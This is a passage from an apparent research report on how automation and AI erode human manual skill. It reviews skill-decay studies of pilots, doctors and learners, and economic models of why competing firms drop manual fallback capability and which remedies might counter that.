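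Ford has gone further than the others by having its veterans teach younger engineers, which could leave it with skilled people after the veterans retire. This will work only if the younger engineers get to find design faults themselves instead of spending their time reading the output of the reprogrammed tools. Ford reports how many veterans it hired and how its cars rank, but not how well its younger engineers can do the work without AI.

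## Measurements of whether people can still do the work

Few companies seem to test how well their staff work without automation, but researchers have done so. Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have measured how quickly people lose skills they stop using, and aviation researchers have tested airline pilots in simulators with the automation off. More recently, others have tested doctors, students and programmers without their AI tools. These tests can reveal a loss of skill before an emergency does. But most of the results come from laboratories, simulators or a few months of records, and only some of the studies compare people with their own earlier performance.

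### How fast unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. In a typical study, volunteers trained on a task, took a test, stopped practising and later took the test again. The review reports the loss in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared. After a loss of one standard deviation, the average person scores lower than about five in six of the group did at the end of training. Losses ranged from almost nothing right after training to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year.

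People lost more skill on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions (1.15 standard deviations), than on physical ones (0.75). They also lost more on tests of accuracy (1.00) than on tests of speed (0.32), so someone out of practice may work at nearly the old pace but make more mistakes. Losses were about twice as large when the second test took place in a different setting from the training. This is worrying because emergencies rarely happen in conditions like those of training, but the result rests on only four data points.

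The review is seriously limited as a guide to automation because laboratory studies supplied 88% of the data, and more than half of the results in the main analysis came from gaps of a week or less. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) addresses much of this limitation with 1,344 results from 457 reports, but it covers only skills with a physical component, such as giving CPR.

| How researchers scored the task | Loss per month without use | Time until half the gain from training is gone |
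|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.08 standard deviations | About 6.5 months |
| Speed | 0.06 | About 13 months |
| Speed and accuracy together | 0.06 | About 11 months |

*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), a dissertation that appears to be an earlier version of the same analysis, found that accuracy declined more slowly when people had even occasional chances to perform the task. It also found that people relearn a skill in far fewer attempts than they first needed. Fast relearning helps an organization that has a week to prepare, but it also means that published figures probably understate the loss, because many studies average several attempts at the second test and people relearn during those attempts. The understatement matters for tasks such as CPR, where the patient depends on the rescuer's first attempt.

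These averages are a poor guide to how quickly people lose skill in any particular job. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, an analysis of 111 results from training relevant to workplaces, found an average loss of only 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap. Most of this research also concerns people who trained to a set standard and then stopped. Earlier reviews that Arthur and colleagues cite considered practice beyond that standard the most important protection against forgetting, so a veteran with 20 years of such practice will probably lose skill more slowly than the table suggests.

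### Airline pilots with the automation off

Unlike these volunteers, who stopped practising, airline pilots who use the autopilot still take off and land, and they are supposed to check what the computers do in between. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested whether that is enough to maintain their manual flying skills.

In one study, 16 working airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. Eleven said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep in practice, but only two said they also switched off the flight director, a display that tells the pilot how to steer. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer.

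The pilots could still fly fairly well by hand. On the approach to the airport area, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 15% of the time with both the autopilot and the flight director off, compared with 8% on autopilot. They made altitude errors of more than 300 feet 10% of the time by hand, compared with 2% on autopilot. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with 16 pilots, only a large difference would have reached significance.

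The pilots had much more trouble with the thinking that hand-flying requires. The table shows how many made a significant error when navigating without the flight computer.

| Task | Pilots who made an error |
|---|---|
| Tune a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Recognise the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
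| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the whole sequence without an error of this kind. Nearly all of them could still work the beacon equipment, but they made errors because they didn't keep checking the chart, working out their position and preparing for the next step, all of which the flight computer normally does for them.

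Casner and colleagues also switched off the warning system and introduced three instrument faults. With one exception, the pilots always noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't work out what. When the altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 slowed down enough to set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots set it off four or more times. The copilot in the simulator had instructions not to help, though a real one would have.

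Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than those who didn't. Casner and colleagues suggest this training may cover only a few familiar faults. Pilots who rehearse the same failure every year learn to recognise it, but don't necessarily learn to diagnose an unfamiliar one.

When an organization only partly reverses automation, people may find the work harder than if they did all of it by hand. In a small experiment, pilots abandoned a landing and climbed away. They made speed errors on 12 of 32 occasions when they steered by hand but kept the flight director and automatic throttle on. With the flight director also off, they made 2.

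Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, so the study shows that experienced pilots make these errors but can't show that they once made fewer. The closest thing to a test of skill loss is a much older experiment, described by Casner and colleagues, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them out of the cockpit for four months and tested them again. The pilots handled the controls almost as well as before, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had declined significantly. The similar results of the two studies make it more likely that the airline pilots had also lost some skill.

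### Recent practice against long experience

*Flying the Needles* (2016) tested how well 126 randomly selected airline pilots could fly a landing approach by hand, using basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the correct path less closely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school.

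Airlines don't assign pilots to long-haul routes at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of pilots who fly them. Lack of practice is still the most obvious explanation.

Casner and colleagues, whose Boeing 747 pilots handled the aircraft well, counted only errors large enough to matter in operation. *Flying the Needles* measured how far pilots strayed from the ideal path. The results seem to conflict, but a pilot's flying can become less precise and still be safe on an ordinary day.

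Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and they fell below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. On a five-point scale where the standard was 4, they averaged 3.2 for take-offs and 2.4 for holding patterns, the loops aircraft fly while waiting to land (U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, 2016). Pilots steer by hand on every take-off, but in a holding pattern they must also work out their position as they go.

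Most of these pilots thought they were in practice, and 80 percent said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Some may have exaggerated, and others may have flown by hand with the flight director on, which gives practice in handling the controls but leaves the computer to work out much of what the pilot should do. In either case, an organization can't find out whether its staff are competent by asking how often they practise.

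### What the US regulator asks of airlines

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, requires an airline pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. The rule is easy to check, but it guarantees recent practice only in the parts of a flight that pilots usually still do by hand.

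For the rest of the flight, the FAA relies mostly on advice. In a January 2013 safety alert, it told airlines to encourage manual flying. *Flightpath Management* (2022), an FAA guidance document without legal force, asks airlines to let pilots fly entire departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, with various combinations of automation switched off. The captain decides when this is safe, considering the weather, traffic and the crew's condition. The document also recommends testing pilots with unexpected problems in the simulator, because many of the exercises they must fly by hand are well known and may not reveal their real skill.

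The guidance doesn't specify how many hours of manual flying are enough. It advises airlines to avoid quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they have validated scientific evidence for the number. This is sensible for safety, because a pilot short of hours at the end of the month might fly by hand on a busy, stormy night to meet the quota. But it also means that an airline can follow the guidance without anyone being able to tell whether its pilots practise enough.

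The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General visited nine randomly chosen airlines and reported in 2016 that the FAA had no process for making sure pilots kept their manual flying skills. FAA officials estimated that airline pilots used automation 90% of the time, but they had no industry-wide data to check the figure. Only two of the nine airlines had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of them told pilots to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers admitted that its pilots rarely or never flew in such environments.

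Simulator training didn't necessarily make up for this. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots should spend flying manually. A pilot who tested others on the FAA's behalf told the auditors that most of them "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during the test, to avoid mistakes. A test that allows this measures the combined performance of the pilot and the autopilot.

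The auditors asked the FAA to develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual training. The agency agreed and cited a 2013 rule that would require more of it, including manually flown arrivals and departures and stall recovery. The auditors replied that the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra training would be enough. Airlines did not have to comply with the rule until 2019, and the detailed guidance came even later, so the audit describes an earlier and probably worse situation. But the auditors' main complaint was about measurement, and a list of required manoeuvres doesn't show how well a pilot flies by hand between training sessions.

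### Doctors who had worked with AI

The best-known measurement of experts' performance after they began using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors detect adenomas. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after.

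Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before exposure to AI and 22.4% after, a fall of about a fifth. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) gives a sample of 1,443 procedures and a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the size of the fall is uncertain. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after exposure to AI.

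It is less clear that the doctors lost skill. A before-and-after comparison can be confounded, meaning that something else changed at the same time and caused some or all of the difference. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* names two possible confounders, the mix of patients and the doctors' effort.

Before doctors had the AI, every colonoscopy was unassisted, but afterwards only some were. If doctors tended to use the AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the patients who had unassisted colonoscopies would have had fewer to find, and the detection rate among them would have fallen even if every doctor was as good as before. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that the researchers recorded, such as age.

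Reduced effort is harder to separate from lost skill. A doctor used to a computer marking suspicious spots may search the screen less carefully when the marking is turned off. The distinction makes no difference to the patient, but it changes the remedy. A doctor who has stopped looking closely may need only a reminder, while one who can no longer recognise a flat growth needs training. Reduced effort seems at least as likely as forgetting here, because only three months had passed and these doctors were still performing colonoscopies, some of them without AI.

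Better study designs could separate these explanations. One would compare the four centres with others that had not adopted AI, as McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay compared hospitals hit by ransomware with hospitals that weren't. If detection also fell by two points at the other centres, only four of the six points could be due to AI. Another would have the same doctors examine the same recorded procedures before and after AI was introduced, to keep the mix of patients constant. But a fall of this size in a cancer test is serious enough that hospitals should start measuring their own doctors without waiting for a perfect study.

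### Learners who never acquire the skill

The doctors in Poland could do the work before they had AI. Students and new programmers often couldn't, so if they do badly without it, they may never have learned the skill. To measure a loss of skill, researchers have to test the same people before and after they start using AI. They can measure a failure to learn by giving AI to some beginners at random and then testing all of them without it.

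*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and some without AI. All then took an exam without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users scored 17% lower in the exam than students who had practised without AI. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

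Because participants were randomly assigned, this experiment is much stronger evidence than the colonoscopy study that AI caused the difference. It also shows that the tool's design matters, although the hint-giving version only avoided harm. Its users more than doubled their practice scores but learned no more than people who practiced without AI, so a teacher or manager who looked at their assisted work would have badly overestimated what they could do alone.

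*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar pattern among programmers. In the study, 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code, with or without an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. *Managing the Human Fallback* notes that the AI users gained little speed on average and were worse at reading and debugging code unaided. Programmers have to debug when the AI produces code that doesn't work. Results also varied with how people used the assistant, so using AI doesn't always prevent learning.

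Both experiments tested people soon after a fairly short period of learning. They can't show whether someone who begins a career with AI will still lack the skill after five years, or will pick it up later from correcting the AI's mistakes. AI has improved since the experiments, which could make the problem worse because learners get fewer mistakes to correct.

Some people may never become experts because no company hires them as beginners. Catrinescu cites American payroll data showing that, by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. Experienced workers in the same jobs had no comparable gap. These figures measure employment, not skill, and economists disagree about how much of the weak market for young workers is due to AI.

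Opinion surveys are a poor substitute for tests of either problem. In a 2026 survey by Boston Consulting Group, about half of business leaders said they already saw workers losing skills. They may be right, but the managers of the Finnish accountants did not notice that their staff were forgetting how to account for fixed assets.

Tatel's finding that relearning is quick applies only to people who have learned the task before. An organization that tests only its veterans will therefore overestimate how fast it could reverse automation.

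### Short spells of manual work and attention

Doing a task by hand can also help people monitor its automation. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had volunteers monitor an automated engine display in a flight simulation while doing two other tasks by hand. At first, all the groups missed many of the automation's failures. Some volunteers then did the engine task themselves for ten minutes before returning it to the automation. Afterwards they detected significantly more failures than those who had only monitored it.

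Ten minutes is little time to give up, and Bainbridge had recommended something similar, a short period of hands-on control in each shift. The experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts, because the volunteers completed it within a few sessions. It also concerns attention, which a person can recover in minutes, rather than a skill that has faded over years.

Casner and colleagues also asked their professional pilots, about every two minutes, what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

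The pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors when they flew without the flight computer. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in errors. Casner and colleagues think that pilots who stop following what the computer does may lose the ability to do it themselves. If so, watching attentively would be a form of practice. But less attentive people might be worse navigators regardless of what they did on earlier flights, and 16 pilots are too few to settle the question.

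### How much practice is enough

If a skill fades steadily, the 2025 averages imply that people lose a quarter of their gain in accuracy after a little over three months without using it. To keep everyone above three-quarters of that gain, an organization would have to schedule practice about four times a year, assuming each session fully restored the skill. US rules use a similar interval. The pilots' requirement covers 90 days, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* reports that a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in each quarter to stay on active status.

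An organization with no measurements of its own can reasonably start with practice every three months and adjust for the task and the staff. Cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones, so staff who diagnose faults probably need to practise more often than those who only operate the controls. Beginners probably need more practice than veterans. Loss of skill matters more in tasks that people must get right on the first attempt, such as CPR, than in tasks where they can warm up, such as counting ballots.

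The evidence is clearer about what people should practise. Most of the errors that Casner and colleagues recorded came from losing track of the situation or failing to diagnose a fault, and pilots had little trouble with the controls. Practice sessions should therefore include unfamiliar faults and have people work out what is happening with decision aids switched off. The Washington Metro's weekly manual driving, for example, kept drivers used to the throttle and brakes, but they still got their speed limit from the computer.

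This kind of practice may be fairly cheap. Casner and colleagues cite evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain cognitive skills, so an airline wouldn't need an aircraft or a full-motion simulator for all of it. An accounting firm could similarly give staff a few old cases to work through in a spreadsheet.

An organization has to decide how much work beginners should do by hand before they get the automated tool. *Managing the Human Fallback* lists several approaches, including a minimum number of cases without AI, gradual access, and a rule that workers commit to their own judgement before they consult the AI. Shell, the oil company, requires new employees to frame a problem themselves first. The experiment with the hint-giving tutor suggests that such restrictions can prevent some of the harm, but nobody has established how many cases without AI are enough.

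An airline or hospital network could run the missing study by randomly assigning experienced staff to different amounts of manual practice, such as none, one hour or four hours a month, and testing them without automation every few months for two years. The tests would need to use unfamiliar problems and record first attempts separately. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* proposes a similar long-term study that links records of people's work to repeated tests. Until someone runs such a study, airlines can't meet the FAA's condition for setting a quota.

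## Models of why competition erodes manual capability

An airline that knew exactly how much manual flying its pilots needed would still have to decide whether to pay for it. Several papers from 2026 model this kind of decision mathematically, mostly for companies that use AI. The models rely on assumptions that may not hold in a given industry, so they can't predict how many firms will lose the ability to work by hand. They are more useful for identifying which incentives would have to change.

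### When a reserve pays for itself

Suppose a company runs an automated system and spends $1.5 million a year on a manual reserve, meaning people who stay in practice and the equipment they need. Each year there is a 5% chance that the system fails and people have to take over. A failure costs $50 million without the reserve and $10 million with it. These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic simple.

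The reserve prevents a $40 million loss about one year in twenty, so it saves an average of $2 million a year. It costs $1.5 million a year, so it is worth keeping. The reserve is worth keeping whenever pD > c, where p is the yearly chance of needing it, D is the loss it prevents and c is its yearly cost. The break-even chance is c/D = 1.5/40, or 3.75%.

Now suppose half the loss falls on customers, who lose power or miss deliveries, and the company doesn't compensate them. The reserve still saves $2 million a year in total, but only $1 million of that goes to the company, which is less than the reserve costs, so the company drops it. A company that bears a share x of the loss keeps the reserve only when xpD > c. When x is one half, the break-even chance doubles to 7.5%. For any chance between 3.75% and 7.5%, the reserve saves more than it costs overall, but the company loses money by keeping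 it.

This assumes that the company knows p, which it usually won't. If the true chance of a failure is 5% a year, the company has a 60% chance of getting through ten years without one. If the true chance is 2% a year, which is too low to justify the reserve, the company has an 82% chance. Ten years without a failure are therefore weak evidence that the company can do without the reserve.

### Adding a rival without a reserve

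For the company that bears the whole loss, the reserve is worth $0.5 million a year after costs. A rival that keeps no reserve spends $1.5 million less in an ordinary year, so it can cut its prices or show investors a higher profit. Suppose this takes business worth $1 million a year in profit away from a competitor that keeps a reserve. The table compares each company's average yearly profit with what it would earn if both kept a reserve.

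| | Rival keeps a reserve | Rival keeps none |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps a reserve | No change for either | Company −$1 million, rival +$0.5 million |
| Company keeps none | Company +$0.5 million, rival −$1 million | Both −$0.5 million |

The companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better without a reserve, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had kept one. A company keeps its reserve only when xpD > c + g, where g is the yearly profit it loses to a rival because it carries the reserve. In this example, a company that would have kept its reserve as a monopolist gives it up if g is above $0.5 million.

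The result depends on customers and investors noticing lower costs but not the missing reserve. Competition can also reward keeping a reserve, if the rival's system fails and its customers move to the company that is still working. One such failure every twenty years, bringing in business worth $20 million in profit, would offset the $1 million a year in this example. Competition therefore erodes reserves most where failures are rare and customers can't easily switch during one.

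*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds the same kind of dilemma in automation generally. The harm in its model is lost demand, because workers who lose their wages buy less. If automating a task saves a firm s and costs the industry ℓ in lost sales, and N firms share the lost sales equally, the firm gains s − ℓ/N. For example, if automating a task saves $30,000 and costs five firms a total of $50,000 in sales, the firm that automates loses only $10,000 in sales and gains $20,000 overall. But if all five firms automate one such task, each saves $30,000 and loses $50,000 in sales, leaving it $20,000 worse off. Talking doesn't solve the problem, because even a firm that agrees everyone should hold back earns more by automating.

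The paper doesn't model lost skill, but its logic also applies to it if firms hire their experts from a common pool. A firm that stops training people keeps all the savings while bearing only part of the resulting shortage of experts.

### Paying for skills that can leave

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that firms have little reason to pay for general training, which is training equally useful to other employers. Once a worker has the skill, other employers will offer a wage that reflects it. The firm has to match that wage or lose the worker, and either way it doesn't recover the cost of the training. *Managing the Human Fallback* quotes Becker as saying that the cost and the return are "borne by trainees, not by firms". Workers accept lower pay while they learn and earn more afterwards.

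In Becker's account, workers pay for the skill. Catrinescu estimates that they financed 93% of the cost of building the expertise that AI now replaces in a typical team. But workers will pay only if they expect later employers to reward the skill, and that reward shrinks as more employers automate the task. Becker's conclusion that firms will not pay for general training is also too strong for many real labour markets. Acemoglu and Pischke showed in 1999 that firms may pay for it if wages rise more slowly than skill, because the firm then keeps some of the gain.

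*Managing the Human Fallback* builds on Becker with a model of a worker who is less productive than the AI. In each of two periods, the AI fails with probability p, leaving the worker to do the job alone. The employer chooses the worker's level of involvement, h, from 0 to 1. More involvement lowers output while the AI works but gives the worker practice.

Let A be the AI's output, s the worker's skill, h the worker's involvement, and p the probability that the AI fails. The worker loses f(1 − h)(1 − p)(A − s) of skill through disuse and gains rhp(1 − p)(A − s) through practice, where f and r are the rates of forgetting and learning. Skill holds steady when these are equal, at h = f/(rp + f). This formula expresses Bainbridge's argument, because the worker must be more involved to maintain skill when the AI fails less often. With the rates behind one of the paper's charts (f = 0.3, r = 0.5),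 the worker must be 57% involved if the AI fails 45% of the time, and 92% involved if it fails 5% of the time.

A firm whose workers can't leave invests in skill up to the point where

p₂R = W′(s₂) + Rd/[b(rp₁ + f)].

The left side of the condition is the extra revenue a more skilled worker brings in when the AI fails in the second period. The right side is the higher wage the firm has to pay, W′(s₂), plus the output it gives up in the first period to build the skill. R is the revenue from a full load of work, d measures how much the worker's involvement affects output, and b discounts the future. As the AI becomes more reliable, p₂ falls and the firm invests less. The AI's output when it works, A, doesn't appear in the condition.

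If workers can move between two firms and care little about learning, each firm invests less in them than it would if they couldn't leave, as Becker predicted. If workers care a lot about learning, a firm may offer practice to attract them, but it offers the most practice to those who are already nearly as good as the AI. Experienced workers could then keep their skills while beginners never develop them.

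The paper also gives an example in which one firm trains its workers fully, another doesn't train them at all, and the second earns 3.6% more by hiring people the first has trained. The example shows that free-riding is possible, but the AI in it fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second, and few companies would automate with a system that unreliable. The model also assumes that workers who are better than the AI never lose skill, which is convenient but doubtful.

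### Good automation and weak reserves

A firm may let human skill fade even if it knows that skill fades and bears every loss. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* models an organization in which people and an automated checker look for errors together. A better checker leaves fewer errors for people to catch, so an extra unit of human skill is worth less while the checker works. Formally, the assumption is ∂²m/∂K∂G > 0, where m is the chance of missing an error, K is human skill and G is the information from the checker. This assumption doesn't hold for every task, since some tools make an expert more useful.

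The paper works out what an organization would do with each of three checkers, if it wanted only to minimise its total costs.

| Checker | Routine practice kept | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | All | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Most informative | None | 99.3% | 21.5% |

The organization with the best checker chooses sensibly by its own standard. Averaged over good and bad times, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organization with the worst checker, and it spends less. Some manual capability is not worth its cost. But the weak manual reserve becomes a serious problem if errors cluster during outages, or if an attacker can choose when to act. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid, for example, disabled the controls and opened the breakers on the same afternoon.

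An organization that bears only part of the harm keeps an even weaker reserve. With the intermediate checker, one that bears 30% of the harm keeps less than a quarter as much skill as one that bears all of it, and catches 23% of errors instead of 50% when the checker first fails. An organization invests nothing if its share of the harm is below about 3% when outages tend to last, or 6% when they don't.

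### Why a firm doesn't switch back

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, consider a firm that gives each task to whoever does it at the lowest cost, after adding a charge for risk. AI gets the task when

C(AI) + λR(AI) < C(human) + λR(human),

where C is the direct cost, R the risk and λ the weight the firm puts on risk. Suppose a person processes an insurance claim for $60 plus $5 in expected errors, while AI does it for $20 plus $30 in expected errors. AI costs $50 and the person $65, so AI gets all the claims. Costs in the model rise in proportion to the work, so the firm gains nothing by splitting the task.

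They then prove that the firm never returns the task to people. The proof assumes that human costs stay fixed, AI's costs and risks never rise, switching is free and no rule requires human work. The result follows almost directly from these assumptions, because AI is already the cheaper option and its costs never rise.

Banerjee and colleagues list better-trained people, greater AI risk, new rules and significant switching costs as exceptions. Klarna and Ford both seem to fit the greater-risk case, since their executives decided the automated work was worse than they had thought. In the insurance example, a new rule that adds $20 to the cost of each claim handled by AI would raise it to $70, and the firm would go back to using people at $65 per claim.

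But the model leaves out fading skill. If the staff are out of practice and their mistakes add $15 per claim, using people costs $80 per claim and the firm stays with AI despite the rule. The model also leaves out reserves, because the firm compares average costs and never pays anyone to stay ready in case they are needed. The result therefore concerns who does the everyday work and can't show that a firm would give up its fallback.

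### When lost ability stays lost

A firm may decide to cut back its use of AI and find that its people don't recover. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models how this could happen. The ability in question is broader than manual skill and includes diagnosing unfamiliar problems and finding new ways to work. Its level, z, runs from 0 to 1 and changes over time according to

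dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z.

Here s is how much searching and testing people do for themselves, which falls as they use more AI. The η term is the ability they build by doing this, and the ρ term is the ability they lose when they don't.

The important assumption is that γ is greater than 1, which means that an hour of practice builds more ability in an organization that still has mentors and good routines than in one that has lost them. Below a certain threshold of z, people lose ability faster than they rebuild it, even after the firm has stopped using AI. To recover, the firm has to push ability above that threshold, for instance by retraining staff or bringing in mentors. If γ is below 1, there is no such threshold and people recover gradually.

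In Battu's main example (η = 4, ρ = 1, γ = 2), ability collapses if AI use stays above 58% of its maximum. The threshold for recovery is z = [1 − √(1 − 4q)]/2, where q = ρ(1 − s)/(ηs). If the firm stops using AI completely, the threshold is about 0.05, so the firm is trapped only if it has lost nearly all its ability. If it only cuts AI use to half the maximum, the threshold is 0.29. A partial reversal could therefore fail where a complete one would have worked. Battu describes the numbers as "not calibrated estimates", so the size of the gap means little, but the threshold is higher for a partial reversal whenever AI replaces people's own problem-solving. Battu also allows for AI that builds ability by making people explore more.

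The Finnish accountants' two years of retraining fit Battu's account of a firm that invests enough to cross a threshold, but they also fit ordinary slow relearning. Individuals usually relearn quickly, so a trap is less plausible for a single worker than for an organization whose experts have all left.

Managers may not foresee the loss. Catrinescu models a firm whose managers plan three years ahead. In the main scenario, the savings from AI are immediate, while output doesn't fall until 2032 and is only 1.5% lower by 2035. The firm's capacity for work that AI can't do starts falling much sooner and is down 41% by 2035. Junior staff can become experts only by doing such work, so a firm that gives all of it to senior staff stops producing their successors.

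### Testing the remedies

A firm could start by counting the costs it now ignores. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from the Santander AI Lab, proposes a scoring system that a role must pass before a bank automates it. The system scores lost know-how, lost resilience, exposure to regulation (including the cost of bringing people back) and damage to trust, each from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.70 or more blocks full automation. But in one of the paper's examples, a loan-approval role with no manual fallback scores about 0.61 for resilience and passes. The paper also assumes that resilience risk falls each year as AI becomes more reliable, although reliable AI is what lets the reserve of manual skill fade. Better accounting also doesn't help a company that already knows it bears only half the loss.

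In the $1.5 million example, that company saves $1 million a year by keeping the reserve, so it is $0.5 million short. The remedies below have to close that gap and preferably also remove the rival's advantage.

If all firms must keep a reserve, each company pays $0.5 million more than it saves, and its customers save $1 million, so there is a gain overall even if the company passes the whole cost on to them. The economic case for shared rules is strongest where a reserve is worth its cost to everyone together but a firm that keeps one alone loses business. The case fails where a reserve costs more than it saves. For example, if the yearly chance of needing it is 2%, each company must spend $1.5 million to save $0.8 million. Rivals abroad may also escape the duty.

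A duty also has to set the right requirement. Banerjee and colleagues show that if a rule sets a minimum share of human work and AI is cheaper, a firm will use exactly that minimum. A firm can meet a headcount rule without keeping its staff skilled. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* instead considers a required level of performance, such as catching half of all errors with the automated checker off. In its example, this requirement adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the best one. Because retraining takes time, staff also need a margin above the required level. If new training takes four months to have any effect and people lose 10% of their skill each month, they have to start 37% above that level to stay above it until the training takes effect.

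Liability makes the company pay for its customers' losses. If the chance of failure is 5% a year, the reserve pays for itself only if the company bears at least 75% of the total loss. Full liability would be enough to make a large company keep the reserve, but a small one can go bankrupt instead of paying. A company with $20 million in assets can lose only $20 million, so going without a reserve costs it an average of $1 million a year. Keeping the reserve costs an average of $2 million a year, including the $10 million loss it would still face one year in twenty. Any company with less than $40 million to lose would therefore drop the reserve. Courts are also slow, and customers may struggle to prove that a reserve would have helped.

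Compulsory insurance deals with the bankruptcy problem if it covers the whole loss and the insurer can check that the reserve is real. The insurer has to charge at least $2.5 million a year if the company has no reserve and $0.5 million if it has one. The $2 million discount is more than the reserve costs, so the company keeps the reserve. An insurer that can't check will charge everyone the same, and the company will drop the reserve. The company will also drop it if the insurance covers only its half of the loss, because the discount shrinks to $1 million, which is less than the reserve costs.

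Companies can cut the cost of a reserve by sharing it. If four companies split the cost of one team, each pays $375,000 a year and saves about $1 million, even though it bears only half its losses. The team can help only one company at a time, but if failures are independent, two or more companies will need it in the same year only 1.4% of the time. If all four use the same AI supplier and it fails, they all need the team on the same day. Each then has a one-in-four chance of getting help, so it saves only $250,000, less than its share of the cost, and has reason to leave the scheme. A shared team also has to know each company's equipment, and a company that expects help without paying may refuse to contribute.

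Somebody else could pay for practice time. A public subsidy of a little over $0.5 million a year would make it worthwhile for the company to keep its reserve, and customers would gain $1 million. An industry levy that funds training could do the same and would ease Becker's problem, because a firm that poaches trained workers would already have helped to pay for their training. Whoever pays should test people's skills afterwards, because a subsidy for practice hours can end up funding hours with the autopilot on. In Battu's model, the money also achieves more if it is spent early, while there are still people to learn from.

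Full liability or well-checked insurance may be enough to make a single company with large assets keep its manual capability. But neither stops a rival with lower costs from winning business in ordinary years. Where that pressure is strong, requiring every competitor to keep manual capability looks like the most reliable remedy, and insurance could help enforce the requirement.

### What nobody has tested

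None of these papers compares its model with records of companies that kept or dropped a manual reserve and later needed it. That would require data on each company's spending on the reserve, its share of the losses, its rivals' prices and the outcome of each failure. The companies and utilities that returned to manual work in recent years published almost none of this. No one has measured g either, the profit a company loses because its rival has no reserve, although the argument about competition depends on it.

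Catrinescu's model is the most closely tied to data. It takes its productivity gains from experiments and reproduces the direction of the fall in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI. But this evidence about hiring doesn't show that firms have lost manual capability, since a firm that hires fewer beginners may still be able to work without its AI for a week. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues set their weights by consensus within their laboratory and applied them to simplified job profiles, not to real decisions with known results.

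Battu proposes an experiment that could test for a trap. Teams would reach the same level of AI use by different routes, some after a long period of heavy use, and then tackle unfamiliar problems. If only current use matters, the teams should do equally well. If the formerly heavy users do worse and a retraining course closes the gap, their past use did harm that cutting back doesn't undo.

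## What rules require and what drills can prove

A rule that made every competitor keep its manual capability would stop any of them from gaining by dropping it. The rule would have to require a fallback and some proof that the fallback works. Most existing laws and official guidance on AI require less, usually only a way to switch the system off.

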